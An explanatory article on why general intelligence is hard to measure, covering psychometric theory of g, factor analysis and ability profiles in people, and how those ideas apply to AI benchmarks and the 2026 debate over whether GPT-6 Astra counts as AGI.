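# Why general intelligence is hard to measure in people and in machines

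## What a measure of general intelligence has to do

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of mental work. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Computer scientists now try to measure it in machines, mostly to find out how close the machines are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with a human-like breadth of ability.

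On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a test intended to track the gap between current AI and AGI, the model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it praised the model and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The steps between a set of test questions and a verdict on intelligence help explain how Brockman and ARC Prize could reach different conclusions about the same model.

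### From abilities to a verdict

Anyone who measures general intelligence, in a schoolchild or a language model, has to do six things: choose which abilities count, choose tasks that use them, choose people to compare with, score the performances, combine the scores, and draw a conclusion from the result. Test makers sometimes take one or two of these steps without noticing. A mistake at any step affects the conclusion, and care in the later steps does not correct it.

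An ability is a lasting property of a person or system that explains success across many different problems. Someone with a good sense of distance parks neatly, reverses a trailer easily and rarely clips a door frame. We can observe these successes, but not the sense of distance itself. A list of abilities to measure is flawed if it leaves out something that matters, and with AI it is tempting to leave out whatever machines lack. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a computer that could do any task a human can, including making coffee and fixing cars. Robotics lagged, and most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, then to the "economically valuable" ones among those. Each change may have been reasonable, but narrowing the definition can bring a machine closer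 to AGI without any improvement in the machine.

A task is a kind of problem, and an item is one scored question or episode of it. For example, parallel parking is a task, and one attempt at a particular kerb is an item. A test can include only a few of the possible items, so those few need to represent the rest. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written theory exam for drivers has imperfect construct validity because a candidate who knows the rules of the road may fail by reading slowly, so the score partly reflects reading speed.

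The tasks in a test can also fail to measure what people later claim the results show. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the company left GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, out of Astra's launch materials. OpenAI did publish results on some office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating multi-step workflows. Those scores may be sound, but they cover a much narrower range of work than the Charter's definition does.

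A raw score means little without other people's scores to compare it with. The usual comparison is the z-score, which is the person's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (the typical distance of its members from that average). If the women of a country average 165 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a woman of 172 cm has a z-score of (172 − 165) / 7 = 1. If their heights follow a bell curve, she is at about the 84th percentile, meaning that about 84% of the group are shorter than she is. The comparison fails when the group is wrong for the question. Among professional basketball players, the same woman would have a z-score below zero. For machines, the group provides the human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The choice of group can reverse the conclusion, because a machine may score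 above the average for ordinary adults but below the average for experienced professionals.

A test score depends partly on luck. Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 73 and 68 kg within a minute is unreliable. A scale that always shows 75 kg for a man who weighs 70 kg is reliable but wrong, so a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, treat an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus an error *E*, and define reliability as var(*T*) / var(*X*), the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between people. Even with a reliability of 0.9, a test with a standard deviation of 15 points has a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or nearly 5 points, so if two people score 3 points apart, their order could easily reverse when they retake the test a week later.

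Scores can also be consistent but inflated. A learner driver who has practised on the examiner's route will do well on the test but may do badly on other roads. The equivalent in AI is contamination, where the system has already seen the test items, or close copies of them, in training. Science News gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the problems while building the model, and outsiders could not tell how much that access had helped.

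Test conditions can also differ from one score to the next. After Astra's launch, the most widely shared comparison put its 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), whose own outlet had published the comparison, showed in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and context during a test.

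Combining the scores removes most of the detail. A school report with a mark for each subject is an ability profile, a set of separate scores instead of a single total. Two pupils can both average 70, one with 70 in everything and the other with 100 in mathematics and 40 in French, and a parent who saw only the averages would not know which of them needed a French tutor. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that AI developers tend to publish one average accuracy figure per benchmark without showing which kinds of question a model got right.

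Averaging scores also assumes an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Finishing times in a race are on such a scale, so a coach can sensibly average them. Finishing places are only ordinal, meaning they give the order of the runners but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a lap. Percentiles are also ordinal, though they look like an interval scale. Among the women in the height example, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes less than 2 cm, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes nearly 8 cm. The percentage of items correct has much the same defect, since ten extra points can come from ten easy items or from ten that almost nobody solves.

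People use test results to draw conclusions about what the test-taker can do outside the test. A driving test in town by daylight gives an insurer some idea of how a person will drive in those conditions, and rather less about how they will drive on an icy mountain road at night. Long experience supports many such conclusions about people, because employers and universities have seen what those who pass a given exam can go on to do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a person's score on the bar exam may not be able to do what that person could. She was talking about the much weaker models of 2024, but her warning doesn't depend on how strong the model is.

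ARC Prize did not take this last step when Astra beat its human baseline. It called the result a major milestone, but pointed out that the environments in its test, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that it had made clear at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Three senses of "general"

Part of the disagreement over Astra comes from people using "general" to mean three different things, rather than from error. A machine can have one of these without the others.

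Three hypothetical systems attempt the same 100 tasks. System A beats most people at 90 and fails the other 10 outright. System B does all 100 about as well as an ordinary adult, and never better. System C can do only 50, but it can learn any one of the others with an afternoon's practice.

If general means doing many tasks, A is the most general. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to this sense because "most" work allows for gaps, although Business Standard notes that it also requires enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. If general means doing all of the tasks adequately, B is the most general. This is the older idea. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and someone who could do only four of those would fall short of that standard.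 The models of early 2025 were far from general in this sense, because they could answer doctoral-level science questions but miscount the r's in "strawberry".

If general means learning new things quickly, C ranks first. ARC Prize takes this view and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". A learner is more efficient if it needs less experience with a new problem. ARC Prize counts that experience in actions, separately from the cost of computing.

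Choosing how to combine scores is also an implicit choice between these. An average will probably favour A, while a rule that counts only the weakest score will favour B. Neither rule can show what C is capable of, because a test of present skill gives no time to practise. Some definitions mix the senses. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on two axes, performance (from "Emerging" through "Competent" up to "Superhuman") and whether they are narrow or general, and they included learning new skills among the tasks that count. Scientific American observed that their paper did not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. Two careful testers could therefore apply the scheme to the same model and disagree.

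Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are common, a single ranking from less to more general hides them, because a gain in one ability might come with a loss in another. Abilities could still be measured separately, and a profile of the scores could show trade-offs that a total would hide.

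### Who acts on the answer

Some governments mention AGI in their AI strategies and policies, and Mitchell pointed out that changing the definition could change how those policies apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition in use. So far regulators have not had to choose a definition before a model could be released. When Astra appeared, no official had to rule on Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived. The American review before release was voluntary and carried no preclearance, and Europe had no check before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

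Laboratories use tests such as the ARC-AGI series to steer development, but their leaders are less sure of the term AGI. Days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed the model's release because of a narrower measurement. The company added safety tests after determining that the model's hacking skills could reach the "critical" threshold in its own safety framework.

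A buyer may care even less whether a system is generally intelligent. A firm that wants software to process its invoices needs to know whether the system can do that, at what cost and with how many mistakes. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he did not think it mattered whether the models were generally intelligent. That seems right for a job on which the firm can test the system first. It is less convincing for jobs nobody has thought of yet. A firm that buys one system for everything relies on performance it has not tested, and a sound measure of generality would be its best evidence of that performance.

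Contracts once attached definite consequences to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft, which has backed OpenAI since 2019, described the terms the two companies had reached by October 28, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The announcement set no test, so the panel would have had to decide which tasks to use, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the scores, even though the two companies had opposing interests in the result.

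Those terms are gone. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27, 2026, under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause had been eliminated. According to *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the independent panel is gone too, as is any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI. So the opinion Brockman gave in September had no effect on the agreement between the two companies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a passage from The New Stack in which he said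 the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Some reporters suspected a similar trigger in Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI. Amazon promised up to $50 billion, and GeekWire found in the filings that it could pay the last $35 billion whenever it liked but had to pay if OpenAI moved to go public or reached a certain milestone. The public version of the filing blacks out the milestone. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which counts against the guess but doesn't rule it out, because the milestone in this deal would trigger a payment rather than end the deal. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amazon had paid the full sum by July 31. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid, so it may have done so by choice.

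## How human abilities differ and how they are related

Psychologists were arguing over whether general intelligence exists long before Gopnik denied it. The main evidence that it does is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common, such as defining words and rotating shapes in the mind. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, which psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (perfectly, in opposite directions).

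### A pattern in schoolchildren's scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, after testing 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He examined 24 children from a village school one at a time to find the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each could detect. To estimate their intelligence, he used the school's ranking of their cleverness and the two oldest children's rankings of the others' common sense out of school. At a boys' preparatory school, he used examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, and a ranking of musical ability.

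The correlations were positive and surprisingly orderly. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, skill in telling two pitches apart correlated most strongly with marks in classics (0.66), followed by French (0.65), English (0.54) and mathematics (0.45). Musical ability correlated 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51 with the same subjects, in that order. Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability plus something specific to that test. If so, the correlation between two tests is the product of how strongly each depends on the general ability, and the ratio of the pitch correlation to the music correlation should be the same for every subject. The ratios run from 0.88 to 1.14, which is fairly close to constant. This agreement may be luck, since with 22 boys a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16.

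Spearman also worked out a correction for unreliable measurement that psychometricians still use. In the village, intelligence and sensory discrimination had a correlation of only 0.38. But the different rankings of intelligence correlated at just 0.55 with one another, and the three sensory tests at 0.25, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a weak correlation. His correction divides 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives 1.02. Spearman concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the result is mostly evidence of how rough his estimates were.

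Spearman had to explain why researchers at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' marks. One reason he gave was that the Columbia staff rushed, running 22 tests on each student in 45 minutes while noting the shape of the student's nose and ears. Another was that a university selects its students, so they differ less in ability than schoolchildren do, and a narrower range of ability lowers the correlations. The strength of the positive manifold therefore depends partly on who takes the tests, but its existence is hardly in doubt. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

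### What factor analysis does

Spearman's idea grew into factor analysis, a family of methods that summarise many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. For example, suppose that ten tests each have a score variance of 1 and that every pair of them correlates 0.4.

The analyst first puts the correlations in a ten-by-ten table, with 1s on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, on the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. Every pair of tests here has the same correlation, 0.4, so the best weights are equal. The variance of a plain sum is the total of all the entries in the table, which is ten 1s and ninety 0.4s, or 46. Weights of 1/√10 reduce that to 4.6. The ten tests have a total variance of 10, so this weighted sum, called the first principal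 component, accounts for 46% of it. The analyst then removes that component and looks for the next largest, but the remaining variance of 5.4 is spread evenly over nine dimensions, at 0.6 each, so none of them stands out.

The g factor is a slightly stricter summary, because it includes only what the tests have in common. If two tests correlate 0.4 only because both depend equally on g, then g accounts for 40% of the variance in each. The component's extra 6 percentage points come from variation specific to each test, some of which remains in the sum. By either measure, more than half of the variation in scores is not shared. Real tests give similar figures. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40% and 50% for g, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper that applies the same kind of analysis to AI models, gives 40–60% for the first component in people.

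Any table containing only positive correlations yields a general factor with which every test correlates positively, as can be proved algebraically. Finding g in a set of scores is therefore not a discovery beyond the positive manifold. g summarises the positive manifold but does not by itself explain what causes it.

### How uneven one person is

People score unevenly across tests because of the share of the variance that g leaves out. In the ten-test example, a person's score on each test is 0.63 times their g plus 0.77 times a part specific to that test. The two multipliers are the square roots of 0.4 and 0.6, and both parts have a standard deviation of 1. A person's g is the same on all ten tests, so it raises or lowers all ten scores equally, and the spread among them comes only from the specific parts. A typical person's ten scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.77 around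 that person's own mean.

On an IQ scale, the standard deviation across the population on any one test is 15 points, so 0.77 is about 12 points. One person's scores on different tests therefore vary almost as much as different people's scores on the same test. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person's best and worst of ten are about 36 points apart on average. Someone whose ten scores average to the population mean would typically be near the 88th percentile on their best test and near the 12th on their worst. Luck accounts for a little of this spread. If each test has a reliability of 0.9, removing the measurement error reduces the typical spread from 12 points to 11.

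Measurements of real people give similar results. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* reports an average spread within one person of 8.69 points across 15 tests, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, which is equivalent to 13 IQ points. The sample consisted of older adults, and the analysis first removed average age trends. The spread differed a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 4.15.

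Averaging similar tests narrows the spread of a person's scores, because the quirks of single tests partly cancel out. Salthouse and Soubelet, in *Heterogeneous Ability Profiles May Be a Unique Indicator of Impending Cognitive Decline*, gave adults 12 tests and averaged them into four abilities: memory, speed, reasoning and spatial visualisation. Among those aged 65 and over whose later decline was ordinary, the standard deviation across the four abilities was 0.48, or about 7 IQ points. Among the tenth who later declined most, it had been 0.59 at the first testing. The difference is real but small, and the two groups overlap heavily, so an uneven profile is weak evidence about how much any one person will decline.

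Two volunteers, aged 44 and 47, had almost identical averages across the four abilities, but the younger one's scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 and the older one's 0.21. Ageing is not the main cause of such unevenness. In a larger sample of 4,775 adults between 18 and 89, the average score fell steadily with age (a correlation of −0.57), while the spread of each person's scores barely changed (a correlation of 0.05).

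Most of this unevenness doesn't come from a single extreme talent or gap. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* (2023) examined 327 healthy adults on 30 measures each and found that no one's scores were abnormally lopsided around their own mean. Clinicians can easily mistake ordinary unevenness for a symptom. *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile in adult* compared adults with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder on a standard IQ test. It classed the scatter between subtests as abnormal in 35% of those with the disorder and 20% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

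### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman's model with one general factor did not explain why tests form clusters. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with a set of "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability, memory and reasoning. He first treated these abilities as independent, but they turned out to correlate, and explaining those correlations required a general factor above them.

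John Carroll, another American psychologist, brought the two views together in 1993 by reanalysing more than 400 sets of test scores. His model has three levels, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn had already separated two of the broad abilities, fluid reasoning (the ability to solve new problems where learned methods don't help) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Later researchers merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC theory. The table lists some of its broad abilities, with examples of the narrow abilities under each.

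| Broad ability | Narrow abilities within it | A test that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction, deduction | Choosing the missing piece of an abstract pattern |
| Crystallised knowledge | Vocabulary, general information | Explaining what a word means |
| Working memory | Memory span, attentional control | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
| Visual processing | Visualisation, mental rotation | Arranging blocks to match a picture |
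| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Copying symbols from a key against the clock |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Associative memory, fluency of ideas | Recalling which words came in pairs |
| Auditory processing | Telling speech sounds apart | Blending separate sounds into a word |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades, and that some researchers now arrange tests for AI by its categories too. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), published in 2008, shows how the levels work. According to *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample*, a person takes ten core subtests, such as Vocabulary, Digit Span and Block Design. These combine into four index scores (verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing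 speed), which combine into the total IQ.

Psychologists have extracted g from test batteries that different teams designed separately, and the resulting g scores correlate above 0.95 with one another. Kovacs and Conway (2019) add that each battery must be diverse enough to include many broad abilities. If it is, the choice of particular tests matters little for the total. By contrast, the "general" factor from a battery of ten vocabulary tests would mostly be vocabulary.

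The evidence for g, at the top of the pyramid, is weaker than the evidence for the clusters beneath it. An analyst can always leave g out and let the broad abilities correlate with one another. Adding g constrains those correlations, which makes the model simpler but means it can't fit the data any better. Horn never accepted g as a real ability, and the disagreement carried over into CHC theory, which is partly named after him.

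Two popular theories divide intelligence further than Thurstone did. In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones as well as linguistic, logical and spatial ones. In 1985 Robert Sternberg distinguished analytical, creative and practical intelligence and argued that IQ tests measure mainly the analytical kind. Both had a reasonable complaint about IQ tests, which leave out much that people value.

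The evidence that abilities are separate is much weaker. Musical ability correlated 0.63 with classics among Spearman's schoolboys, which gives some reason for doubt. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of reasoning, language and spatial ability shared a strong general factor, and the main exceptions were abilities that depend heavily on movement, the senses or personality. In 2003 Linda Gottfredson reviewed the case for practical intelligence and concluded that the evidence did not support Sternberg's claim of a general ability distinct from g and as useful for predicting success. Gardner also relied on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare another. Such injuries show that abilities have separate parts in the brain, but the abilities could still be correlated across people, just as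 the health of separate organs can be.

### Why the scores correlate

The oldest explanation of the positive manifold is that g is a single real thing that causes all the scores. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g later in the century, suggested it was the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck suggested it was the efficiency with which nerve signals travel. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this explanation with a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings correlate from place to place because they all depend on temperature, and a factor analysis of the readings would recover temperature.

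Nobody has found a common cause for the correlations between mental abilities. One promising candidate, the integrity of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Mental speed is another, but Kovacs and Conway point out that attention seems to account for much of the link between speed and IQ. A common cause may still exist, but after a century of searching, it is reasonable to ask whether the correlations need one.

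In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that mental tests can all correlate with one another without sharing a single general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds and each of ten tests draws on 40 at random. Any two tests then share 16 bonds on average, and 16 out of 40 gives a correlation of 0.4. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the first principal component holds 46% of the variance, just as it would if a single general ability produced those correlations. Yet the chance that any bond is used in all ten tests is only about one in a hundred.

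Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, defends Spearman against this argument. Every bond can in principle contribute to any test, so in his view the bonds are just general ability divided into small pieces, and the proportion of them that a test requires is its dependence on g under another name. Thomson also never explained how a mind facing a problem would select the right number of bonds. These objections weaken sampling theory as a picture of how the mind works, but it survives as a statistical argument, because mathematicians have shown that no analysis of the scores can tell the two models apart. Jensen objected on the evidence that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the others alone, whereas he thought that shared bonds should make the damage general.

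Van der Maas and colleagues developed another alternative, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves reasoning, and better reasoning makes it easier to guess what new words mean. Their equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

*dxᵢ/dt* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ/Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ*

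Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is its rate of growth, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on a person's genes and environment. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

In an example with only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning each help the other with a strength of 0.3, and their limits vary equally across people and are uncorrelated. When the two equations are solved, adult vocabulary is proportional to its own limit plus 0.3 times the limit for reasoning, and adult reasoning is proportional to its own limit plus 0.3 times the limit for vocabulary. The correlation between the two adult abilities is then 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, although no separate common factor influenced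 both.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that under mutualism the correlations should start weak and strengthen through childhood, whereas g is already stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is wrong. A more practical objection is that training one ability usually does little for others. The model can partly account for this, because a few weak links between abilities are enough to make all the correlations positive.

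Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's theory but is more specific. Its shared elements are executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and block distraction. Many kinds of tests use them, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for verbal or spatial tests. The shared processes are also a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the instructions will fail both a vocabulary item and a rotation item, however good their vocabulary or spatial skill. But a person with excellent attention will still fail the vocabulary item if they don't know the word.

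The bottleneck accounts for findings that are harder to explain in the other ways. Correlations between tests are stronger among people of low ability than among people of high ability, as we would expect if weak attention limits people of low ability on every test but rarely limits people of high ability. A person's worst performance on cognitive tasks also predicts g better than their best performance does. Repeating digits backwards, which needs more control of attention than repeating them forwards, correlates more with g. Kovacs and Conway predicted that correlations would weaken more at high ability in tests of working memory than in tests of simple short-term storage, and in 2019 they reported that this was the case.

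Kovacs and Conway acknowledge a weakness in their account. "Executive processes" is still a loose label for whatever manages complex, goal-directed behaviour, and until researchers specify those processes better, it will be hard to say exactly which tests should share them. Kovacs and Conway insist that the processes are several and largely independent, and so are not g under a new name. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a common cause, sampling and mutualism could each be part of the explanation. Good statistical fit won't decide among these explanations, since a standard model with a strong g fitted scores that researchers had simulated from overlapping processes with no general ability.

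### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Even a perfect account of g would only explain why people differ. Jensen, who believed in g, wrote that it is not a mental process such as memory or perception. He argued that a researcher could discover a process by watching one person, but "a factor could be discovered only by observing a number of persons". Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike. That person could still reason, remember and make mistakes, but would have no g, because there would be no other people to compare them with.

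Scores on different mental tests are correlated, so if John beats most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably beat most people at mental rotation too. But the correlations don't show that he used the same general ability on both tests. Brain injuries count against the idea that he did, since damage in one place can ruin spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse.

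Changes in test scores across generations are also evidence against g. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only two or three points in half a century. A defender of g can reply that generational changes and brain injuries affect specific abilities rather than g itself, and some have argued this about the generational gains. Kovacs and Conway find the reply much less convincing for brain injuries, because it leaves g with no obvious place in the brain.

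They conclude that IQ is an index, like a measure of national competitiveness or socioeconomic status. A high socioeconomic status consists of things like a high income and a degree, and doesn't cause them. In the same way, they argue, people have a high g because they do well on many tests, and g does not cause them to do well. An index can still be very useful, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income and even health and longevity among the things that g predicts. But on this view, it would be odd to look for the index inside one person's head, and researchers looking for causes would do better to study narrower abilities. A profile of abilities is also more informative than a total score for people whose abilities differ widely, who are most common among high scorers because correlations between abilities are weaker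 in that group.

### How far to trust a profile

Even if a profile of separate scores is more informative than a total, measurement error limits how many separate scores are worth reporting. The WAIS-IV total has a reliability of 0.98, and when 298 people took the test twice, about three weeks apart, their totals correlated 0.96. The narrower scores are less reliable, and the differences between them are less reliable still.

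Take two subtests, each with a reliability of 0.9 and a variance of 1, that correlate 0.8. A clinician wants to know whether a patient is really better at one than the other. Across people, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each score contains an error variance of 0.1, and the errors add up to 0.2 when one score is subtracted from the other. Half of the variation in the differences is therefore luck, and the difference score has a reliability of only 0.5. The general formula is

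reliability of a difference = (average reliability of the two tests − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Subtracting one test score from another removes most of what the two tests share, which both measure well, and keeps all the error. On an IQ scale, someone whose two abilities are equal would show a gap of 7 points or more about three times in ten. Ten subtests form 45 pairs, so almost everyone will have some gaps that look meaningful.

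Clinicians and school psychologists nevertheless interpret profiles of subtest scores, often to explain why a child struggles at school. The school psychologists Marley Watkins and Gary Canivez studied pupils who had taken the same IQ test twice, nearly three years apart, and found that the strengths and weaknesses in their two profiles agreed little better than chance. Canivez and Eric Youngstrom later extended the criticism to tests built on CHC theory. They argued that most of the reliable variation in the scores reflects g, that the scores for broad abilities add little to the prediction of school achievement, and that psychologists should base their decisions mainly on the total score.

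CHC's defenders, among them Kevin McGrew and Joel Schneider, answer that a competent psychologist compares broad abilities, each measured by several tests, and doesn't read much into a single subtest. The difference between two broad scores can be reliable enough to be useful. If each score has a reliability of 0.95 and the two correlate 0.6, their difference has a reliability of 0.88. The defenders also object to how analyses reach the conclusion that broad abilities add little. When g is entered first, everything the abilities share is attributed to it, and only the remainder goes to the broad scores. That order makes sense if g is a cause. If g is an index of those same abilities, as Kovacs and Conway argue, there is no strong reason to enter it first.

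The opposite mistake is to distrust the total whenever the profile is uneven. Slaughter's *Does Scatter Matter?* describes how experts and training programmes have taught psychologists that large differences between index scores make the total unsound, although existing research challenges this rule. One version, from Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman, sets the limit on the WAIS-IV at 23 points between the highest and lowest index. If the four indexes correlate 0.5 with one another, this gap averages about 22 points, so the rule would reject the totals of many healthy people.

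## Whether machine abilities have the same structure

Factor analysis works on any table of scores. Researchers can replace people with AI models and mental tests with benchmarks, which are published sets of items with a rule for scoring them. They can then ask how many dimensions the table has. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), one of the papers that does this, calls the analogy with psychology "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". This caution is sensible because positive correlations always yield a general factor, whatever causes them.

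Models' scores on different tests can correlate for reasons quite unlike those in people. A company chooses a model's size, its training text and the skills to train hardest, and some months later it releases a successor that is better at nearly everything. Developers also publish thousands of lightly altered copies of one another's models. And a model can answer ten thousand items without getting tired, so its scores contain less luck than a person's, which alone raises the correlations.

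### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The data favoured three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (mainly predicting the next word of a text). Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), which a single general ability could not account for. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors reproduced the correlations poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 where the usual standard is 0.95. A second method, better suited to small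 samples, also gave three factors.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

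The planned model, with the four human abilities beneath a general one, failed. For two of the four, the part not due to the general factor had a negative estimated variance, which is impossible. A model with a general factor and only one narrower factor, combining subject knowledge with reading, fitted acceptably. The machines therefore showed the positive manifold without the human division of abilities beneath it.

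The correlations were stronger partly because the tests were long and therefore reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

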